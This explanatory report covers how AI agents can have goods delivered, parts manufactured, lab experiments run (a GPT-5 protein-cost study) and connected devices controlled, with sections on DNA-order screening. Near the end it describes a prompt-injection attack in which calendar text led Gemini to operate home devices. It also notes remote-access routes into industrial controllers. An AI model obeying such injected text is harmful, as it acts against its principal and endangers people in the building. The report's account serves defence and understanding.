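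Customers mostly use delivery drones and robots by ordering from a participating shop. They generally can't hire one to carry a parcel of their choosing between two private addresses, and on food apps the platform decides whether a robot or a person makes the delivery. An agent can therefore have an item such as cough syrup delivered by drone, but only where the service operates and offers that item. Shop staff often load the machine. A Wing drone lowers its package on a line, so nobody has to take it by hand, but the customer usually has to walk out to a pavement robot and unlock it with a phone.

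### Checks on senders, goods and recipients

Carriers mostly want to know which person or firm is responsible for a parcel, and have less reason to care whether a person or a program filled in the form.

Courier companies first check customers when they open an account. Uber and the merchant agree on the structure of a new Uber Direct account before deliveries begin, and DoorDash requires a payment card before it gives a developer access to real couriers. These steps identify a business and a cardholder. If the principal has already completed them and given the agent the credentials, the courier company receives the agent's requests as the principal's own, so the account check doesn't separately constrain the agent. The bank can still decline a payment.

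Air freight has stricter rules because a parcel could bring down an aircraft. In the United States, airlines may carry cargo on passenger flights only for "known shippers", businesses that an airline or freight company has vetted. In the European Union, security staff must screen cargo before it flies unless it comes from a "known consignor", a business whose premises an inspector has approved. An agent working for an approved company can book under that company's status, but the company's staff must still pack and protect the cargo as the rules require. Someone who posts a small parcel seldom deals with these schemes directly, because the carrier handles security for what it accepts.

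An existing account helps much less with dangerous goods, which include ordinary products such as perfume, aerosols and lithium batteries. The sender has to classify, pack and mark the item correctly. For air shipments under the full rules, the sender must also sign a declaration, and the people who prepare the shipment need training. Small batteries inside a device often qualify for simpler rules. An agent can draft the paperwork from a product's safety sheet, but a trained person has to look at the box. If the agent misclassifies the contents, the principal may unknowingly make a false declaration.

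Customs authorities identify the importer, who is responsible for the declaration and any duty, by a number. Businesses in the European Union use a registration number, and importers in the United States usually give a tax number. An agent can enter its principal's number, and a customs broker whom the principal has authorised can file the declaration. That makes importing fairly easy to automate for a firm that already does it. A parcel to a private person abroad is less predictable, because the carrier may ask the recipient for a tax number or payment, and a recipient who wasn't expecting the parcel may well refuse.

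Some deliveries require an identity check on the person who receives the goods, even if someone else ordered them. Retailers need these checks for alcohol and other age-restricted products. Cartwheel, which makes delivery software, has fields in its delivery records for the name on the recipient's scanned identity document, their date of birth, a signature and photographs. Even if an agent orders wine through its principal's account, the principal or another adult must be at the address with identification to receive it, so a delivery to an empty office would fail. Most parcels don't require such a check, and couriers often leave them on the doorstep.

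### A brake cable across the city

Suppose a bicycle-repair shop runs out of a particular brake cable, and a parts store eight miles away has one for $20. The repair shop has an agent and an approved DoorDash account. The agent orders the cable for pickup, and the repair shop's owner approves the payment on her phone. When the store sends a message that the cable is ready, the agent requests a DoorDash courier.

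DoorDash's *Pricing & payment* gave a list price in August 2026 of $9.75 for deliveries within five miles, plus $0.75 for each further mile up to 15. The trip therefore costs

$9.75 + (3 × $0.75) = $12.00,

and the cable costs $32 delivered, before sales tax and any tip. The shop might pay a different price through another DoorDash service. DoorDash's *Request delivery drivers with Drive On-Demand* advertises flat fees of $6.99 to $10.99 per order.

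Four people take part. The owner approves the purchase, a store employee packs the cable and hands it over, the courier drives it across the city, and a mechanic receives it. If the owner authorised small purchases in advance and the courier left the bag at the door, only the two people from outside the repair shop, the store employee and the courier, would be needed. By comparison, the $40 parcel collection advertised on RentAHuman was still open after two days.

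Courier fees rise quickly when a delivery fails. DoorDash charges the card at booking, and the shop has to ask the support team for any refund. If the mechanic is out when the courier arrives and the delivery allows returns, the courier can take the cable back to the store for 60% of the original fee, or $7.20. A second attempt costs another $12, which would bring the repair shop's courier fees to $31.20 for a $20 cable.

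## What can an agent have manufactured remotely?

An agent can order an object that nobody stocks from an on-demand manufacturer, a company that makes parts from customers' own design files. Xometry, Protolabs and SendCutSend make mechanical parts this way. PCBWay and JLCPCB are best known for printed circuit boards, the flat boards whose copper tracks connect electronic components. These companies take small orders from new customers and price many of them automatically. But the customer has to supply the design, and if it is flawed, the factory may still follow it and make a useless part.

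### From file to parcel

An order for a mechanical part starts with a computer-aided design (CAD) file, which records the part's exact shape. An agent can write code that generates this file, or work inside an engineer's CAD program. Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026) describes a connector that lets Claude create, change and inspect shapes in a running session of Fusion, a common CAD program.

SendCutSend, which cuts and bends sheet metal and other materials, has written an ordering guide for language-model agents. The agent uploads a file and confirms whether the drawing is in inches or millimetres, because the wrong unit would make the part 25.4 times too large or too small. It then picks one of 178 materials and can add services such as bending or powder coating. It sees the price immediately.

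SendCutSend has no minimum order. The agent needs a browser because orders are placed through a website, not an API. It can get a price without an account but needs one to check out, and the company asks agents not to automate checkout without the user's explicit authorisation.

Software calculates many of these prices, but staff often make the final decision. Xometry passes work to a network of partner workshops, and after checkout its experts review whether the part can be made. At JLCCNC, JLCPCB's sister service for machined parts, the automatic price is for reference only, according to its *CNC Machining Ordering Guidelines*, and staff set the final price and lead time. The service gives no automatic price for orders of more than 20 pieces, files that contain several bodies, or features that its software can't recognise.

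Ordering through an API is most common for circuit boards. JLCPCB's *JLC API Platform* offers quotes, orders and tracking for boards, 3D prints and components. However, JLCPCB reviews applicants' past orders and business situation before granting access, and it intends the ordering API for companies with a regular monthly volume. A new customer's agent would probably have to use the website or go through another company. For example, tscircuit's *Ordering API* lets software request quotes for boards that JLCPCB will make. Xometry's public API is for the workshops that make the parts, and its listed functions are for retrieving accepted jobs and their status, not for buying parts. Fractory, another manufacturer, says it is building an MCP server and has a waiting list for customers.

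When staff find a problem, they e-mail the customer. PCBWay's *POST api/Pcb/PlaceOrder* includes a field for the buyer's e-mail address for this purpose. An agent can reply, but if staff ask whether a certain hole matters, it needs to know what the part is for.

Workers then make the part, inspect it and hand it to a courier. They normally check the part against the order, so if the agent specified a hole in the wrong place, a part made that way passes inspection.

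### A valid file and a working part

Language models now produce valid design files much more reliably than they produce good designs. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on detailed specifications for 106 objects, such as chairs, tables and card holders. Each model had one attempt to write a program that generates the CAD file. Software checked whether the solids were closed and did not overlap, and whether the right components were connected correctly. Another AI model judged from drawings whether the object looked sturdy and fit for its purpose.

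GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, produced a file for 99% of the objects, but only 58% passed every check. Still, models have improved quickly, from 2% for GPT-4o to 8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35% for GPT-5.5. Astra's lead may be partly due to running through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while the others ran through a different service. The specifications listed the components and their connections, so the models didn't have to work out what to build. Nobody manufactured any of the designs, including the reference designs.

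Objects with moving parts are harder to design. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked for designs of 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters. In a physics simulation, a design had to do everything the request called for without its parts running into each other. Given only the written requirements, Astra passed 1 of the 46 tasks and xAI's Grok 4.6 passed 3. In one of Astra's failed designs, a bicycle's steering assembly cut through the frame.

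The two models passed 8 and 10 tasks when they could use a simulator freely. They passed 22 and 19 with a system that turned the requirements into tests and reported failures in detail. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did best with this system but solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four models tested did worst on tasks where parts have to grip, slide or lock against each other. Astra configured the final tests for every design, including its own, although a separate program decided whether each design passed.

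A clamp that works in simulation can still jam once built, because friction, material and fit vary. Zhang and colleagues 3D-printed and assembled a few of the mechanisms, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-driven timer. These prototypes show that some of the designs can be physically built, but the researchers chose which ones to show, so they don't give a success rate.

In *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model working alone led to a printed part that suited its task in 5 of 24 trials, compared with 8 for fixed rules and 16 for a system that also gave the model information about the part's geometry and about printing. With that system, 18 parts printed successfully, but two of them didn't suit their task. The trials covered only four CAD models, so other parts could give quite different results.

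To route a circuit board, a designer draws the copper tracks between components. In *PCBWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds only if it makes every required connection and every track obeys the design rules, for example by keeping a minimum distance from its neighbours. Large boards remain an open challenge for agents under this test. Industry mostly uses older rule-based routing software, which an agent could also run, but that software rarely completes complex boards either.

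A board that follows all the rules may still not work, because the agent may have connected the wrong pins in the circuit diagram or run a sensitive signal past a noisy one. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans the routes before drawing them, and reports a substantial gap between completing the connections and having an electrically validated design. A small sensor board has few connections, so the agent is more likely to make a mistake in choosing the components and the circuit than in routing the board.

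### Tolerances, materials and time

No factory hits a dimension exactly, so a designer has to leave room for error. SendCutSend's cuts are typically accurate to within 0.005 inches (0.13 mm), and its bends to within about one degree on smaller parts. A one-degree error moves the edge of a 100 mm flap by 1.7 mm, which is enough for a screw to miss its hole.

The agent's own errors can be larger than the machine's. Dong and colleagues measured the gaps between fitted components where they could, and Astra's differed from the reference design by 0.33 mm on average, more than twice SendCutSend's cutting tolerance. Some of those gaps may still have been acceptable, because each specification allowed a range.

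Each process also limits the choice of material and size. SendCutSend anodises only aluminium, and its parts can typically measure up to 44 by 24 inches. PLA, a common 3D-printing plastic, softens at around 60°C, so a case that works on a desk may sag on a car's dashboard. An agent can easily look up such facts if it knows where the object will be used, but the request may not include that information.

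A single part can be expensive even without a minimum order, because somebody has to prepare the machine whether it makes one part or fifty. In June 2024, Hubs (2024), another online manufacturer, quoted €238.75 for one copper plate measuring 59 × 137 × 2 mm, plus €15 for shipping. The quoted lead time was 23 business days, plus three for quality control and customs. SendCutSend's typical turnaround is three to five business days, so lead times vary widely with the process and supplier.

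### A damp sensor for the village hall

Suppose the village association wants to know when its storeroom gets damp. The secretary's agent designs a small board with a humidity sensor, a radio chip and a battery holder, and a printed plastic case with air slots. A finished sensor from a shop would probably cost less than shipping these parts, so a sensible agent would suggest that first. The example is still useful because the job is easy and safe.

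To have the manufacturer solder the components too, the agent has to supply the pattern of copper pads for each component and a parts list with the supplier's part numbers, as Raspberry Pi Official Magazine explains for one board-design program. In its assembly terms, JLCPCB advises customers to check the position and polarity of components in the production file and warns that it can't optimise its assembly line for a particular order. If the battery holder is backwards in the file, the factory may well solder all five boards that way.

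This calculation assumes that five assembled boards cost $80 and one case costs $35, both including shipping, so the first order costs $115. These prices are round figures, not quotes. The calculation also assumes that the order takes two weeks, because iRobotics, a student group at the University of Illinois, tells its members to expect about a week for production and another for shipping when they order machined parts from China.

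Now suppose that any version of the board has a 60% chance of working, that any version of the case has a 60% chance of fitting, and that these chances are independent. Both are right the first time with probability

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

If the agent redesigns and reorders only what failed, each part needs 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 orders on average, so the expected cost is 1.67 × $115, or about $192. The association has to wait for whichever part takes longer, which averages 2.1 rounds, or just over four weeks, not counting testing time. There is a 29% chance that two rounds won't be enough.

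The 60% is a guess, and the second version should do better than the first if the agent learns why the first one failed. How much it learns depends on the secretary. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models only a pass or fail for each simulation instead of a detailed report, Grok's successes fell from 19 to 8 and Astra's from 22 to none, partly because Astra stopped some runs early. An e-mail from the secretary that reads "it doesn't work" puts the agent in a similar position. To tell the agent more, she would have to measure voltages or find a neighbour who can. One change to the design can also force another. For example, if the agent moves the battery holder, the old case may no longer fit.

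Somebody still has to assemble the sensor. The secretary puts in the battery, connects the board to her computer so that the agent can load its program, closes the case and hangs the sensor in the storeroom. She could also hire someone to do this. For a product that already works, a contract manufacturer can take over much of the job, and MacroFab has an API for ordering assembled boards, managing stock and shipping products to customers. But the manufacturer needs assembly instructions, and good ones are hard to write for a product that nobody has assembled yet.

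### What manufacturers check

Manufacturers ask whether a part is legal to make and whether they want the customer's business. They put much less effort into finding out whether a person or a program designed the part.

Rules on prohibited items concern the object being ordered. Midlands 3D's *Our Policy on 3D Printing Firearms* bans anything that the British printing company believes is related to firearms or that could count as a weapon part. According to FacFox's *Legal explanation of our policy to prohibit orders of weapon*, staff can refuse a weapon order before production, or a security check can find it before dispatch. If the security check finds it, FacFox destroys the parts and keeps the money.

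Export controls restrict which goods and technical drawings may leave a country. In the United States, ITAR covers military items, and the EAR covers mainly civilian items, including some with military uses. The customer normally has to declare whether a part falls under these rules. If a drawing carries export-control wording but the customer did not declare the part as controlled, Xometry pauses the project, according to its *Drawing Discrepancies in ITAR, EAR and CUI*. Staff then ask a responsible person at the customer's company for the part's classification or a written statement that the rules don't apply. An agent that reuses an old drawing with vague legal boilerplate could easily cause such a pause.

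By uploading a file to Fictiv, the customer guarantees that it contains no controlled technology beyond a few permitted categories. An agent that uploads a drawing to get a price may therefore give this legal guarantee on behalf of a principal who has never seen it.

One 3D-printing service requires extra documents, review and approval for export-controlled parts, according to its help page *Can I print Export Controlled items?*. Exporters of such goods may also ask for an end-user statement, which is a signed declaration of who will use the goods and for what purpose. An agent can fill in this form, but the manufacturer will want a person or company to take responsibility for it.

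Other checks concern only the customer. Hackaday's *JLCPCB Locking Accounts, Mentions Risky IP Addresses, Activities* (2025) describes customers who learned by e-mail that JLCPCB was closing their accounts after a review by its "Risk Control Team", with no right of appeal. The company mentioned a history of risky IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. An agent that runs on a shared server could be considered risky because of what strangers did from the same address, even if its own orders were harmless.

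The customer may not know who makes the part, either. In 2022, BIS, the American export-control agency, suspended the export privileges of three US companies that had sent customers' drawings, including some of space and defence prototypes, to China for 3D printing. According to BIS, the customers had not known about this or agreed to it.

Even a careful reviewer sees only what the customer sends. The same file for a plate with four holes could describe a camera mount or a weapon part. Midlands 3D says it is increasingly hard to be sure that it never unintentionally prints weapon components. In a forum post, *Question regarding unclear content policy*, a customer of the printing service i.materialise asked whether its ban on models "intended for the weapon industry" covered parts for airsoft, a game played with replica guns. The rule depends on intention, which a reviewer often can't tell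 from the shape of a part. A DNA synthesis company can at least compare an order with the sequences of known hazards.

Manufacturers can ask what a part is for, but when an order comes through an intermediary, they may not be able to ask the person who knows. JLCPCB states that it has no access to information about its API partners' customers. If the village association ordered its board through such a partner, JLCPCB could review the partner's business and inspect the board, but only the partner could ask the association about the storeroom.

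## What can an agent do through a cloud laboratory?

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose instruments customers operate remotely through software. Like a factory, it works from a customer's file, but it mainly sends back measurements instead of goods. This suits an agent well because it can check the measurements and use them to plan the next experiment, whereas the agent that ordered the village banner had to rely on a photograph or the secretary's word.

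In the most detailed example so far, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected the GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and had it look for a cheaper way to make a protein. OpenAI announced the results in February 2026 in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, and Smith, Wong and colleagues gave the technical account in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

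### From a specification to a measurement

Ginkgo's laboratory consists of carts, each with one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator, and a robotic arm that moves samples on and off it. A track carries the samples between carts in standard-size plastic plates. GPT-5's experiments mostly used plates with 384 tiny wells, each holding a separate reaction.

Cloud laboratories use a protocol language, a formal way to write instructions that specify every volume, time and instrument. Machines need this detail, whereas a written method for human scientists leaves much to the reader's experience. At Ginkgo, staff write protocols for the company's Catalyst software. Once a protocol exists, other software can run it repeatedly with different values.

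Before a run starts, validation software checks whether the laboratory can carry it out. The software may reject a plate because an ingredient isn't in stock or because the requested liquids would overflow a well.

Catalyst then schedules the work, and because many experiments share the same carts, samples sometimes wait. Smith and colleagues normally incubated the plates for 20 hours, but this could stretch to 30 when the laboratory was busy. An agent needs to know about such delays, or it may attribute a poor result to the mixture when the delay caused it.

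The robots dispense the liquids, incubate the plate and measure the light from each well. Custom software turns these readings into a data file for the model. In the first three rounds, GPT-5 received little more than the amount of protein in each well. Later it also received the raw light readings, the batch numbers of the ingredients, any dispensing errors and the actual incubation times.

Staff prepare the ingredients, load them and remove the used plates. They also deal with problems that the software can't fix. In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical mixtures gave very different yields. Staff tested how well the machine dispensed the liquids, then diluted some and replaced others that formed solid particles. The typical variation between copies of the same mixture fell from over 40% on some early plates to 17%.

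### What GPT-5 could request

The researchers chose cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. They tested it with a green fluorescent protein that laboratories often use as a benchmark. Because the protein glows, an instrument can estimate the amount in a well from the brightness. The goal was to reduce the total ingredient cost per gram of protein.

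GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time, with four copies each of 78 mixtures on every plate. It could choose ingredients from a list and set their volumes within limits. The validation software fixed the plate layout, the number of copies and the required control samples. GPT-5 could not write instructions for the instruments, because Ginkgo's staff wrote all the Catalyst protocols.

It could, however, use its laboratory notes to ask the researchers for new ingredients, which they had to obtain for it. It suggested so many that the researchers had it rank them, then bought the ones that were commercially available. They couldn't buy most of the enzymes it requested.

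Smith and colleagues report that only two of the 480 plates they ran in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to override a required volume, which made the reactions too large. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, so the wells received only two of the ingredients it had chosen, both sugars. The researchers added a rule to catch the first kind of error.

The 0.4% error rate describes designs that had already passed validation. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail validation. An agent working without this step would probably waste more plates, and a failed experiment uses far more resources than a failed check.

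### Six rounds of experiments

The work took six months, and the last three rounds took only two of those months. This table shows Smith and colleagues' figures for each round.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without example mixtures or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
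| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, the leading published recipe, more data, and improved DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from the fourth round |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide written by human experts to select designs |

OpenAI's announcement says the six rounds used 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. Smith and colleagues give these figures for the whole project, and count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds. The plates in the table add up to 480, but the mixtures add up to only 28,008. OpenAI also calls the 36,000 mixtures "reactions" in one place, but the laboratory made four copies of each mixture, so the number of individual reactions was several times higher. The project produced almost 150,000 data points.

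Performance jumped in the fourth round, but it is hard to say why because the researchers made several changes at once. GPT-5 could now search the literature and analyse data on a computer, it had the best published recipe to start from, and Ginkgo had improved the DNA and the cell extract.

### Where the savings came from

The published recipe was by Olsen and colleagues, who had released it in August 2025. It cost $1,676 per litre of reaction mixture and produced about 2.4 grams of protein per litre. The cheapest mixture from the GPT-5 project produced 3.04 grams per litre, and its reported cost per gram implies a cost of about $1,283 per litre. The two costs per gram are therefore

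$1,676 ÷ 2.4 ≈ $698 and $1,283 ÷ 3.04 ≈ $422,

a reduction of 40%. The yield rose by 27%.

GPT-5 may deserve credit for only part of this saving. The new mixture was about $393 per litre cheaper, but only around $65 of this came from ingredients other than cell extract and DNA, by far the most expensive components. The rest came from using less of those two. The six best mixtures all contained the same amounts of extract and DNA, which the robots added to each well in fixed volumes. It seems that the researchers set these amounts and GPT-5 found combinations of cheaper ingredients that worked well with them.

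The improved extract may also have raised the yield. Smith and colleagues took the old recipe's figures from Olsen's paper, so the comparison doesn't show how much protein that recipe would have made with Ginkgo's extract.

Both headline figures come from reactions in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the robots' 384-well plates. Staff did the tube tests by hand for the promising mixtures from the fourth round. In the plates, the cheapest mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with about 0.25 for the old recipe. Another GPT-5 mixture reached 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, but with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the exact size of that improvement is uncertain.

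OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover only one protein and one cell-free system. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine of them, and six were abundant enough to see with a standard laboratory method. Making the others might require another round of experiments.

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their paper's list of contributions shows how many people were involved. Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents during the runs, and six others monitored the laboratory remotely. Further staff made the DNA and the cell extract. All the authors were current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which also paid for the study.

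GPT-5 nevertheless chose thousands of physical actions, learned from their results and chose better ones without a person approving each mixture, which the agents in earlier examples mostly could not do. This was delegated action, because the researchers had set the goal and the list of ingredients, but GPT-5 had a lot of freedom within those limits.

### Other ways to connect a model to a laboratory

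*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an early system of this kind that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Coscientist searched the web, read instrument documentation and wrote code to carry out known chemical reactions on a liquid-handling robot, though a person still moved plates between devices. It also wrote code that Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial cloud laboratory, ran to analyse a sample.

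A model can also direct experiments that people carry out instead of robots. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse introduced Robin, a group of agents that proposed experiments and analysed the data in a search for a treatment for an eye disease. Human scientists did the laboratory work. Before the Ginkgo project, OpenAI had worked with the company Red Queen Bio to improve laboratory procedures using GPT-5, and Red Queen Bio's scientists carried out the experiments.

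In these cases, the scientists were the intermediaries and could notice that a liquid looked cloudy or that an instruction made no sense. A robot would miss such problems without a suitable sensor or check. But a few people at a bench could not easily have tested nearly 30,000 mixtures in six months. Automation therefore helps most when an agent needs many small variations on one procedure. If it needs a new procedure every day, staff have to write and test each one before the robots can run it.

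### Getting access as a stranger

Employees of OpenAI and Ginkgo planned the study together, and Ginkgo's engineers wrote the software that connected GPT-5 to the laboratory. GPT-5 did not find Ginkgo online or open an account itself, so the study doesn't show whether an agent could have arranged any of this for a customer Ginkgo didn't know.

Commercial cloud laboratories have mostly sold access through contracts with companies and universities. A contract gives the laboratory a known organisation to bill, and to hold responsible if a sample damages an instrument or injures someone. The laboratory also has to find out what the customer's samples contain, whether its staff can handle them safely and whether its instruments can do the work. An agent can draft the project description and answer technical questions, but its principal has to sign the contract and take responsibility for the answers.

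Once the laboratory has accepted the principal as a customer, the agent may be able to start runs under the principal's account, as it can with a courier company. Its requests then have to pass the validation software, which mainly checks whether a run is possible. A tightly limited menu like the one GPT-5 used also restricts what an agent can do with the equipment. A laboratory that offers many instruments and accepts customers' own materials has to rely more on staff to review each project.

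An agent rarely needs a cloud laboratory for a single measurement. Suppose the village association wants to know whether its pond is polluted. Its agent could order a test from an ordinary environmental laboratory, which would send a bottle and instructions. The secretary would fill the bottle and post it back, and the laboratory would e-mail a report. If she takes the water from the wrong part of the pond, the report may be accurate for the sample but misleading about the pollution the association is worried about.

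### Who has to screen DNA orders

Ginkgo built the DNA for GPT-5's experiments and paid another company, Genewiz, to produce it in bulk, so GPT-5 never had to order any. An agent working on a different biological project might need to buy DNA, which can be like placing an ordinary online order. The customer submits a sequence as text, and the supplier makes that DNA and ships it.

Responsible suppliers compare the ordered sequence with databases of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they check the customer. If the order contains a sequence of concern, they look into the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Databases are less helpful with new sequences, including ones designed by AI, that don't closely resemble a known threat.

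For a long time, suppliers ran these checks mostly by choice. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how, in 2006, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agreed on a common approach to screening, but nobody could force other suppliers to follow it. Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is still "largely an honor system" and that a supplier that skips screening can win the order from one that takes the time to do it.

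The United States first tied screening to research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that a 2024 framework required federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that met basic standards. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

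Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. NIST, a government standards agency, will test the screening systems. Suppliers must also verify their customers and report flagged orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that suppliers must keep records of screening and customer interactions for at least eight years.

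The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They will have to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. This matters for automation because a laboratory with such a machine doesn't have to wait for a supplier to accept and ship an order.

An agent that buys for a federally funded university could look up approved suppliers on a public list. Buying from a cheaper supplier that isn't on the list could be a violation, which can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university would have good reason to let its agents order only from the list.

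The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place without federal funding. Suppliers may screen orders from these customers anyway, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to. The US health department's older guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, applies more widely but only recommends checks.

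Congress could close this gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A related bill is before the House of Representatives, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November. California has been considering its own rules. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

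Britain's guidance is also voluntary, but it applies to all suppliers and users, whoever funds them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that, under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and request updated details every 18 months. For sequences from some regulated organisms, they should also request proof that the customer is legally allowed to have them. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a law on screening.

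In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that aims, among other things, to prevent misuse of biotechnology. *Closing the implementation gap* proposes a common EU framework for screening sequences and verifying customers as part of that effort. For now, an agent's order may face different checks depending on the supplier, the country and the source of the principal's money.

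Like carriers and manufacturers, DNA suppliers check for a responsible customer, but not whether a human placed the order. But if a supplier flags an agent's order, its staff can ask what the DNA is for, and someone at the customer's institution has to give a convincing answer.

### Written help and hands-on skill

An agent without access to an automated laboratory could instead give a person instructions. That person would have to do the work that Ginkgo's robots and staff did, and good instructions might not be enough. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of how well 153 people with little laboratory experience could perform biological tasks with possible dangerous uses.

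Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use language models. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which participants had been in which group, and independent judges assessed the work. Most earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

About four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about which group was better, but almost everyone in both groups failed to complete the sequence. The models may have helped with parts of the work, since participants who used them did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

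Before the trial, models had beaten experts on tests of biological knowledge and of how to fix faulty laboratory procedures. But a novice at a bench may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may describe it so poorly that the model gives her the wrong advice. She also has to carry out each step by hand, and a small early mistake can ruin days of work.

The participants used models from mid-2025. Newer models might help more, especially if they can watch the work through a camera and point out mistakes. The trial also didn't test what an experienced technician could do with a model's help. An agent that needed laboratory work done would have good reason to hire such a technician, who would already have the manual skills. The technician could also ask what the experiment was for.

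## Which connected devices and industrial controllers can an agent reach?

Laboratory instruments are a small part of the machinery that accepts commands over a network. Front doors, boilers, car chargers, office ventilation and water pumps can too. An agent that controls one of these needs no worker, courier or factory, and the result can follow within a second. But someone must already have installed and connected the device, and the agent needs the owner's permission or a way to break in.

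### From a message to a moving part

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into motion, heat or flow, such as a motor that slides a bolt, a heating element or a motorised valve. A controller is a small computer that sends the actuator its signal, usually after reading a sensor. An agent sends its commands to the controller, or to a service that passes them on.

Suppose the village hall has a connected thermostat, and the secretary asks her agent to heat the hall to 19°C by 7 p.m. The agent sends the new target to the thermostat maker's servers, which check the agent's credentials and forward the command. The thermostat reads 12°C, which is below the target, so it switches on the boiler. The agent doesn't have to make a payment, but the gas will appear on the association's next bill.

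The agent can confirm the result better here than on most routes, because the same connection carries readings back. An hour later, it may see that the hall has reached 15°C, though that reading comes from one spot on one wall. Similarly, a connected lock may report that the bolt is out while the door stands open.

Cars receive commands in much the same way, through the maker's servers and a mobile network. In a large building, an agent would normally change a setpoint, which is the target value for a room's temperature or airflow. The building-management system would then calculate how far to open each valve.

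Factories and utilities use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that open valves and run pumps. Operators watch and command them through software called SCADA. The industry calls all this equipment operational technology, or OT, to distinguish it from office IT. Hammer explains in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that plants once kept their controllers and screens on site, whereas operators now check plants from home and equipment vendors log in from other states. Remote access saves trips and lets two people run a plant that used to need six, but an intruder could use any of these connections to get in.

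### Devices that the owner has linked

A device's owner can authorise an agent to use it by linking the device to the agent, much as she would link it to a phone app. Access without the owner's permission is unauthorised, even if the agent's own principal ordered it, as when a burglar tells his agent to unlock someone else's door.

Connecting an agent to home devices is now fairly easy. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, both assistants built on language models, can control lights, thermostats, blinds and plugs. Home Assistant, free software that runs on a small computer in the house, can act as an MCP server, which lets other companies' agents use the devices connected to it. The owner chooses which devices to share. Not sharing a lock is safer than carefully instructing the agent not to open it, because an agent without access can't unlock the door by mistake.

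Most of these integrations let an agent switch something on or off, set a level or start a routine. Assistants often require a PIN before they unlock a door. Tesla lets owners authorise outside software to lock the car, warm the cabin or start charging, but such services generally don't let the software drive. In an office, the facilities manager can restrict an agent to target temperatures between, say, 18 and 24°C, which prevents it from freezing the pipes, though it could still make people uncomfortable.

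An outsider can sometimes misuse an authorised link without breaking into the device. In August 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that text in a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent treats a stranger's text as if its principal had written it. The researchers warned Google, which added protections. The secretary's agent would face a similar risk if it read booking requests from the public and controlled the hall's front door. She could let it control the heating but not the lock.

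Ordinary failures can have physical effects too. When part of Amazon's cloud service went down in October 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep's connected beds complained that the beds were stuck too warm or in a raised position. No AI agent was to blame, but an agent that controls a device through the maker's servers may be unable to undo its earlier actions if those servers fail.

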